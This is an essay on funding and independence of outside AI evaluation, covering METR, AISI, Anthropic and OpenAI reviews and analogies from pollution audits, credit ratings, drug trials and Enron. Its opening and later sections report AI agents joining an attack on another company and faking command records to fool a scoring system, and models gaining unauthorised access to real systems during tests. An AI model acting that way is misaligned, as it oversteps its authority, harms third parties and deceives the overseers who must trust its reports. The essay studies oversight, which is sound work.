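METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read in that time, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warned that these agents had made mistakes and that it could not rule out that they had lied.

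About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their activity seemed aimed more at learning how ExploitGym scored their work than at stealing the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible as set. In at least 96 transcripts, agents faked the records of commands, apparently as small tests of a way to deceive the scoring system.

METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, and METR used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered, could redact anything that was not public, and limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. It added one of the seven questions, on whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, and the impossible tasks did turn out to matter, but it was also the one most likely to spread the blame. The agreement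 did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were any good.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that developers will accept unwelcome tests. Few companies would enjoy reading METR's findings about themselves, but the break-in was already public and the victim was another company. OpenAI had taken most of the embarrassment before METR arrived, and an outside account may have looked better than silence. Inviting investigators to look into an incident that nobody else knew about would have been a harder test of OpenAI's openness. The investigation also excluded the questions with the most bearing on OpenAI's future models, which were about training and remedies.

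An evaluator that charges no fee still has a reason to be lenient if it needs developers to invite it back. METR wrote that it had been aware its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks its models pose. METR reviewed the August 2026 report's section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They ran no tests and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had brought them in, and METR's standard policy is not to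 accept payment for independent assessments.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

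This review was what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, and its verdict was much harsher than most companies would choose to buy. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

Anthropic's unused veto is hard to interpret. Anthropic might have let any verdict through, or it might have let this one through because the reviewers agreed with its main claim. Only a review that found the risk unacceptable could show which is true. Such a review may become more likely, because if the models were safe mainly because they lacked ability, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model.

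### The British cyber range

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest hacking test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network, one of a series the institute built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its designers gave it stronger defences than earlier versions and did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

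The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists good reasons for caution: the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public could not expect the same result just by telling GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a real company.

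AISI is publicly funded and designed the test, but it could hardly have tested the models with their safeguards off without OpenAI's cooperation. The computing was cheap, since AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, and a dozen runs would have cost roughly $2,000. The expensive part must have been building the network and employing people who knew how to do it.

OpenAI might well have bought a similar test. Irregular, another outside organisation, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that an attacker could use the model to do real harm, though the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Cyber capability is therefore not neglected, and developers have some reason to welcome a high score, because customers who want help defending their own networks may take it as a recommendation.

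The public money added a result that other people could use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. A developer can issue the same warning, but organisations may listen more readily to a government agency, which has no product to sell. AISI also expects to test other developers' models, which would allow it to compare companies, something a single company has little reason to commission.

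An earlier AISI test is better evidence that a public body will publish what a developer would prefer to keep quiet. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on this on 4 August, even though it also embarrassed AISI, which had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic then studied the transcripts itself and published its study alongside an independent report.

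### Why developers have let critics in

Developers have been more open than the worked example would suggest. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR internal models and non-public information. OpenAI has funded some independent research. In its May *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic had supplied confidential material for that review, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

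In October Anthropic went further by giving six METR evaluators access comparable to an employee's, without the power to veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

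Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who can report what they think. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. This fits the earlier point about believable reassurance, since an evaluator that Anthropic could silence would be of little use to the company. Anthropic also has political reasons for using outside evaluators, since it had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

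Developers can also learn from preparing for an outside evaluation. By July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while they were gathering material for METR and before METR had read any of it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

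Some of this openness may exist simply because people at these companies are worried about what they are building. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. Doing so must have hurt them commercially, which counts against the view that companies always give in to commercial pressure.

But a company can change its mind. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objected in September that Anthropic could take away any authority METR would have over it. The October terms then gave METR firmer rights to publish, but no right to stay. American broadcasters, too, became less generous with free time once the 1934 threat from Congress had passed.

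Access is cheap for a company of Anthropic's size, so it could probably continue through a bad year for profits. It is more likely to end because of a particular finding, such as one that would delay an important model when a rival was about to release its own. No published evaluation has yet put a developer in quite that position.

The closest example is in two METR documents dated 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,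 on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for evidence about how quickly a company can do research, and METR was free to disclose the redactions. Even so, readers who want to know whether the threshold was crossed have to take METR's word for much of the answer.

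## Who pays for independent evaluation now?

Developers run most of the evaluations they report, and a small number of charities, companies and governments fund much of the rest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* gives the best overall picture, matching every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, just over two per system card.

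The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and developers fund some of these evaluators. Their funding is also more concentrated than random pairing of funders and evaluators would produce, but this is to be expected because foundations specialise and tend to support people they already know. The overlap between developers matters more than this concentration. When two developers each cite an outside evaluator, a reader may count two separate checks, although the same foundation may have paid for both.

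The researchers could count only what evaluators and funders disclosed, so they would have missed a contractor whom a developer paid but never named. They also gave a short questionnaire the same weight as several weeks of expert work. System cards can omit important work, such as METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which METR published itself. The outside share of the total effort could therefore be well above or below 32 percent. The count also doesn't show how much anyone spent.

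### What charities give

METR is funded mostly by donations. Its listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Its first large sum, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run by the conference organisation TED. METR says it has never taken money from AI companies, but it uses many free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models.

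METR has tightened its rules on gifts. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it said it would accept donations from individual employees of developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by these employees or at their direction, according to *Why donate?*. The new rule costs METR donations because it excludes many of the people who understand its work best and can most easily afford to support it. METR also competes with the same companies for staff, and it said in the appeal that fundraising limited its hiring.

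Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and builds tests of what models can do, depends much more on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more. Those with stated amounts total about $50.1 million since June 2022, and $47.8 million of that, or 96 percent, came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. One grant in October 2026 accounts for $22.7 million. Epoch AI also earns money from contracts, but it says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. If Coefficient Giving stopped giving, Epoch AI would be closer to CPB's position in 2025 than to that of the local stations, which had other income.

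This kind of income can be uneven. Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three people who investigated OpenAI's agents, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to tax filings cited in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. The drop probably looks worse than it was, because American charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor promises it. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood now has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That would last more than 12 years at the 2024 rate of spending, so Redwood presumably plans to grow.

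### What governments give

Britain has spent the most public money on evaluation. The government started what is now the AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year. The money also pays for research on safeguards and for grants, and the institute is one of METR's donors.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2024 Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million. In June 2026 two members of Congress published a draft bill that would also have the centre license private evaluators of the most advanced models. $10 million is unlikely to be enough for the centre to both evaluate models and license evaluators well.

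The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, buys much of its expertise from outside. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety over several years. METR earns a small part of its income by advising the office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

Charities also pay for some of the evaluation that governments use. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, gave $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month project to test how far models manipulate people and give the AI Office the results before the office's new enforcement powers began in August. Founders Pledge also funded tests that another non-profit, FAR.AI, was developing for the office. Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, paid for several sets of test questions that the British and American institutes used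 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

There is a good case for this, since a charity can usually approve $200,000 faster than a public body can run a tender. But a charity's priorities can then affect which tests a regulator has ready, and public and charitable money become harder to tell apart. For example, a system card might credit a government institute with a test that a foundation paid someone else to write, and METR's donations include some British taxpayers' money.

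### What developers pay for

The AI Safety Fund is the closest thing the industry has to a pooled fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set it up in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. It makes grants for research on new ways to evaluate models and find their weaknesses. One would expect developers to pay for shared methods like these together. An independent non-profit ran the fund at first, but the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, took over in 2025, so it is no longer a pooled fund in the strict sense.

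Developers spend much more on direct contracts. Epoch AI has done paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and says it puts any profit into its public research. It seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

Epoch AI's best-known contract is with OpenAI, which agreed to fund FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after Epoch AI had approached several possible funders. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and can see the questions and answers for all but 50. Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's role until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. One of Epoch AI's leaders later said that it should have been more open. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability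 and not safety, but the same terms would be a serious problem in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that has the answers could train its model on them.

Anthropic has made the largest commitment so far. In September 2026 it hired the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company and attack its models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment with Anthropic's aims. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026) adds the two amounts together, but Accenture's half is partly an investment in a service it can sell to others.

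*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its announcement that money for this work should come from a pooled or government source, and that it was paying directly because neither yet existed. Governments already paid for some evaluation, and the AI Safety Fund was a pooled source in a loose sense. But Anthropic's claim is fair as a comment on scale, because the fund started with about 1 percent of what Anthropic alone expects to spend.

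Under the standard Anthropic set out in October, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets the financial part. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. The evaluation team, from Accenture's Faculty business, might depend on the contract much more. The operational part is harder to meet because, as Stanciuc points out, Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns fees for helping other companies adopt AI, so a damning report could hurt part of its business. Large accounting firms face a similar conflict when they sell consulting to the companies they audit.

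Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before they know what standards to check against.

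State laws will add to the demand for independent evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an Illinois law that requires large developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. A California law lets evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require developers to hire them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers now control the terms whether they invite an evaluator in or pay one, and that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI and stand to gain from a better-funded market, but the contracts and voluntary commitments described here largely support their argument.

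### A day and a half of OpenAI's revenue

The independent part of this spending is small, as a rough total shows. The table leaves out developers' own testing and their direct contracts, and converts pounds at about $1.33 and euros at about $1.16.

| Source of money | Amount | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, one year | $88 million | Also pays for research and grants |
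| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | Probably covers several years |
| Gifts to Epoch AI listed for 2026 | $27 million | Some of it is for tracking data centres |
| METR's money from the Audacious Project | $17 million | Dates from 2024, and METR has other donors |
| EU AI Office's request for technical help | $10 million | Covers several years |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one year | $10 million | The 2024 limit for its predecessor |
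| AI Safety Fund | $10 million | The sum at its start, partly from developers |
| Total | $198 million | |

The total mixes different years and counts some long grants as if their recipients would spend everything at once, which makes it too high as a yearly figure. It also includes work that is not evaluation, but leaves out smaller evaluators and most of METR's donors. The true yearly figure could easily be half or twice as large.

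OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). The whole $198 million equals 0.4 percent of that, or about a day and a half of revenue. Even twice that total would be less than 1 percent.

The comparison with Anthropic's contract is more worrying. Anthropic expects to spend $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, on building up evaluation with one firm. That annual amount is about as much as all the sources in the table provide together. Unless the independent sources grow, developers may soon be paying for most outside evaluation. Some evaluation is still done without payment, though, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed.

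### Donors who own part of the industry

Critics argue that charitable money is less independent of developers than it appears. Part of their complaint is that so much of it comes from one foundation. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding. The essay is careless with figures. It also gives $336 million as the foundation's total giving to all causes since 2011, when the actual total is more than $4 billion. But Epoch AI's own list of gifts supports the general point, and Coefficient Giving has publicly appealed for more funders to enter the field.

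Some of the largest donors have also invested in AI developers. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune by co-founding Facebook, now Meta, which also develops AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Tallinn gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025 and has been the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to funding for both Epoch AI and METR. Moskovitz has reportedly moved a large Anthropic holding into a non-profit vehicle. That would remove his personal profit, but the non-profit would still have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

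Epoch AI keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares and argues that any gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. This makes sense as financial planning, since an institute that studies AI will be busiest during an AI boom. But it fits badly with Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess, at least if Epoch AI's portfolio includes a company whose models it tests.

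These ties may soon become much stronger. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, has projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if the two companies list their shares. One percent of that would give evaluators $400 million a year, twice the total in the table.

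Anthropic's founders and staff will probably give some of their wealth to AI safety. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of them have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and favours AI safety as a cause. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of developers increasingly depends on how highly the market values them. If so, evaluators could lose funding just when they find a serious problem, because the finding might lower the value of the shares that fund their work. The Ford Foundation, which paid much of the cost of educational television in the 1950s, avoided this conflict because its money came from the car industry.

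The family tie that critics mention most often is the marriage of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025, after he had left the foundation. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports no evidence that his job has influenced the foundation's grants, but says that nothing is in place to prevent it. That criticism goes too far, because Coefficient Giving has a *Conflict of Interest Policy*, which acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to the communities that benefit from its grants. The policy says that these ties give staff useful knowledge but also create conflicts, which it aims to deal with openly and fairly. However, a policy for staff cannot do much about friendships with a founder who has left.

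Coefficient Giving's staff have also answered critics with a list of colleagues and grantees who had criticised developers in public. The list wrongly included journalists whom the foundation had never funded. The rest is some evidence against the idea that its funding keeps people from criticising developers, though it can't show how many others kept quiet.

*EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, an essay from March 2026, argues that funders and evaluators who share friends, advisers, sources of information and a financial interest in Anthropic's success will tend to reach similar conclusions without anyone ordering them to. It presents this as a testable prediction, and concedes that government money and foundations from outside effective altruism could dilute the effect if they grow fast enough.

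Comparing how evaluators treat different developers could show whether donors' shareholdings influence them. A donor who holds Anthropic shares would lose from a harsh report on Anthropic but might gain from one on OpenAI, so evaluators under this influence should be gentler with Anthropic than with its rivals. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are evidence against such influence, since METR has found one of the company's safety arguments inadequate and another far from convincing. But METR has fewer ties to these donors than Epoch AI or Redwood does, and there are too few reports for a proper comparison.

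METR's critics object more to its social ties than to its funding. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges argues that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

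METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed common minimum conditions for independent work, which cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should step aside. But few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked at the companies that build those models or know people who work there, so a strict version of the accountants' rule might leave very few qualified evaluators.

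METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees addresses the most direct conflict, but it may not cover every conflict the listings create. METR also accepts money from pooled charitable funds, including one run by the adviser Longview Philanthropy. An Anthropic employee could give to such a fund, and its managers could then choose METR without the employee directing the gift. METR could close that gap by asking these funds where their money comes from, but it might then have to turn down some of its largest potential grants.

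## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

Researchers in other fields have found that evaluators usually reach conclusions more favourable to a company when that company pays them. But a company that pays often also chooses the evaluators and decides whether to publish the results, and most studies cannot fully separate these influences.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court concluded that government inspections were failing to control industrial pollution and ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards were strong on paper. An audit firm could serve the same factory for no more than three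 years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers and the regulator changed the audit system in 2009 and 2010. The researchers studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and picked 233 at random for the reform. At those factories, they chose each auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the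 readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also made surprise visits to some factories that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported suspended dust within the legal limit at 93 percent of these factories, and in a narrow band just below the limit at 73 percent. The colleges found it over the limit at 59 percent.

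Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factories reported about 85 percent of readings as within the limit, while the colleges found that only 56 percent were. At the reformed factories, this gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Such firms reported more violations at the factories the researchers assigned them than at the factories that hired them, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement.

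About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

But the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings would cut the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories probably improved most because the regulator rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but did so more than 70 percent of the time when pollution was over ten times the limit. An honest AI evaluation would similarly have less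 effect if nobody acted on a bad result.

### Payment was one of four changes

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. They doubted that some of the changes would have worked alone. A factory that paid into a pool but still picked its auditor could have chosen a lenient one. Without the repeat visits, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings.

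There is some evidence about two of the changes. Reported pollution at the reformed factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at factories outside the scheme once the colleges began rechecking their work there. Both results suggest that checking mattered, although the researchers did not randomise either change separately.

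The experiment is therefore better evidence for combining assignment, fixed pay and checking than for a rule against taking a company's money alone. METR, for example, takes no fee from developers, but they still decide whether to give it access.

The reform lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

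### When Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers

Credit ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, so researchers could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bond before and after S&P changed.

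*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with a greater potential conflict of interest, as measured by larger expected fees or lower credit quality.

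The higher ratings may reflect good news that investors had not heard, rather than favouritism. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied both agencies' switches and found that after an agency began to charge issuers, its ratings predicted default more accurately and promptly, relative to those of an agency that investors paid. Its more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. Bonsall argues that a company with a contract tells the agency things that the public does not know.

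Both explanations may be right, since an agency could learn more from its clients and still favour the most valuable ones. There is also evidence of bias from long after the 1970s. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of debt that caused much of the damage in the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's internal monitoring team judged these products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades.

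Bonsall's argument matters for AI because developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. But Anthropic gave METR confidential material without paying it, so evaluators do not always need a paid contract to get inside information.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of the industry-funded ones would.

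Cochrane found that the industry-funded studies were no worse than other studies on the usual measures of quality, and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Cochrane rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low.

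Comparisons like these have a serious weakness, because companies may choose to test drugs that really are better, or test them against weak alternatives. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

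Oostrom made the same kind of comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's measured advantage over the placebo, or over the least effective drug in the trial, was 49 percent larger when its maker sponsored the trial. The estimate was about 15 percent smaller in trials that came after the drug's approval. The gap was much wider between trials sponsored by different companies than between company-sponsored trials and trials that no company sponsored. This makes sense because the maker of the competing drug has reason to want the opposite result.

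Most of the effect came from selective publication. Trials were more likely to be published when they favoured the sponsor's drug, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Differences in dose, trial length or patients did not explain the effect, although companies may have differed in ways Oostrom could not observe. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials publicly before starting them. Other research practices changed in those years too, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

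For AI, this suggests that who controls publication may matter as much as who pays. A developer could pay for ten honest evaluations and mislead the public by publishing only the six that went well. It could also mislead the public if it can redact the findings of an evaluator it doesn't pay.

Some medical studies do not fit the pattern. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry involvement and the size of effects in trials of heart treatments, but only 12 percent of those trials had no industry funding, so it could easily have missed a real difference. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal experiments on statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, showed smaller benefits when companies sponsored them. The company-sponsored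 studies still reached favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28).

One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to spend millions on human trials needs to know whether the drug works. Bias is probably also more likely in tests AI developers run to reassure other people than in tests they run for themselves.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the value of a good name

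The best-known case of a compromised evaluator is Arthur Andersen's audit of the energy company Enron. Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, also sold Enron consulting services. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, a little more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed at the end of 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen "looked the other way" because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

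Andersen as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron, whose fees were well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, so the partners there had a stronger incentive to keep it. Accenture's AI evaluation team could also have more reason to keep a client than Accenture as a whole does.

Research on auditors' fees is less conclusive than this one case. Since 2001, American companies have had to disclose what they pay their auditors. Some early studies of these disclosures found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditor were more likely to manipulate their reported earnings. Others found no clear link, or found that auditors who sold more consulting were just as willing to warn that a client might fail. This evidence is too mixed to support Koivula and Tlaie's claim that such incentives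 "systematically bias findings toward management-friendly outcomes".

Auditors can favour a client without intending to. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If that is right, honest auditors and disclosure rules are not enough to prevent bias.

After Enron, Congress put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require this. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

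Defenders of paid evaluation argue that reputation keeps evaluators honest, because clients have no reason to buy approval from an evaluator known to approve everything. Andersen's clients did leave quickly once the scandal broke, and a 2002 conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2005, finished the firm. But fear of losing clients had not prevented the audit failure, and the clients left only because Enron's collapse exposed the accounts.

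Reputation can also reward the wrong behaviour. Under Gujarat's old system, a factory that wanted a clean report would look for an auditor known for leniency. Even there, Duflo and colleagues found some signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large evaluators, but say recent American history suggests it is not enough without regulatory oversight.

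AI developers have a better reason than Gujarat's factories to hire a strict evaluator, because they want customers and governments to believe the result. But an evaluator's mistakes may not come to light for a long time. If it wrongly concludes that a model could not help build a weapon, nothing may happen for years, and meanwhile its reputation will look as good as that of an evaluator that was right.

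### Other payers have interests too

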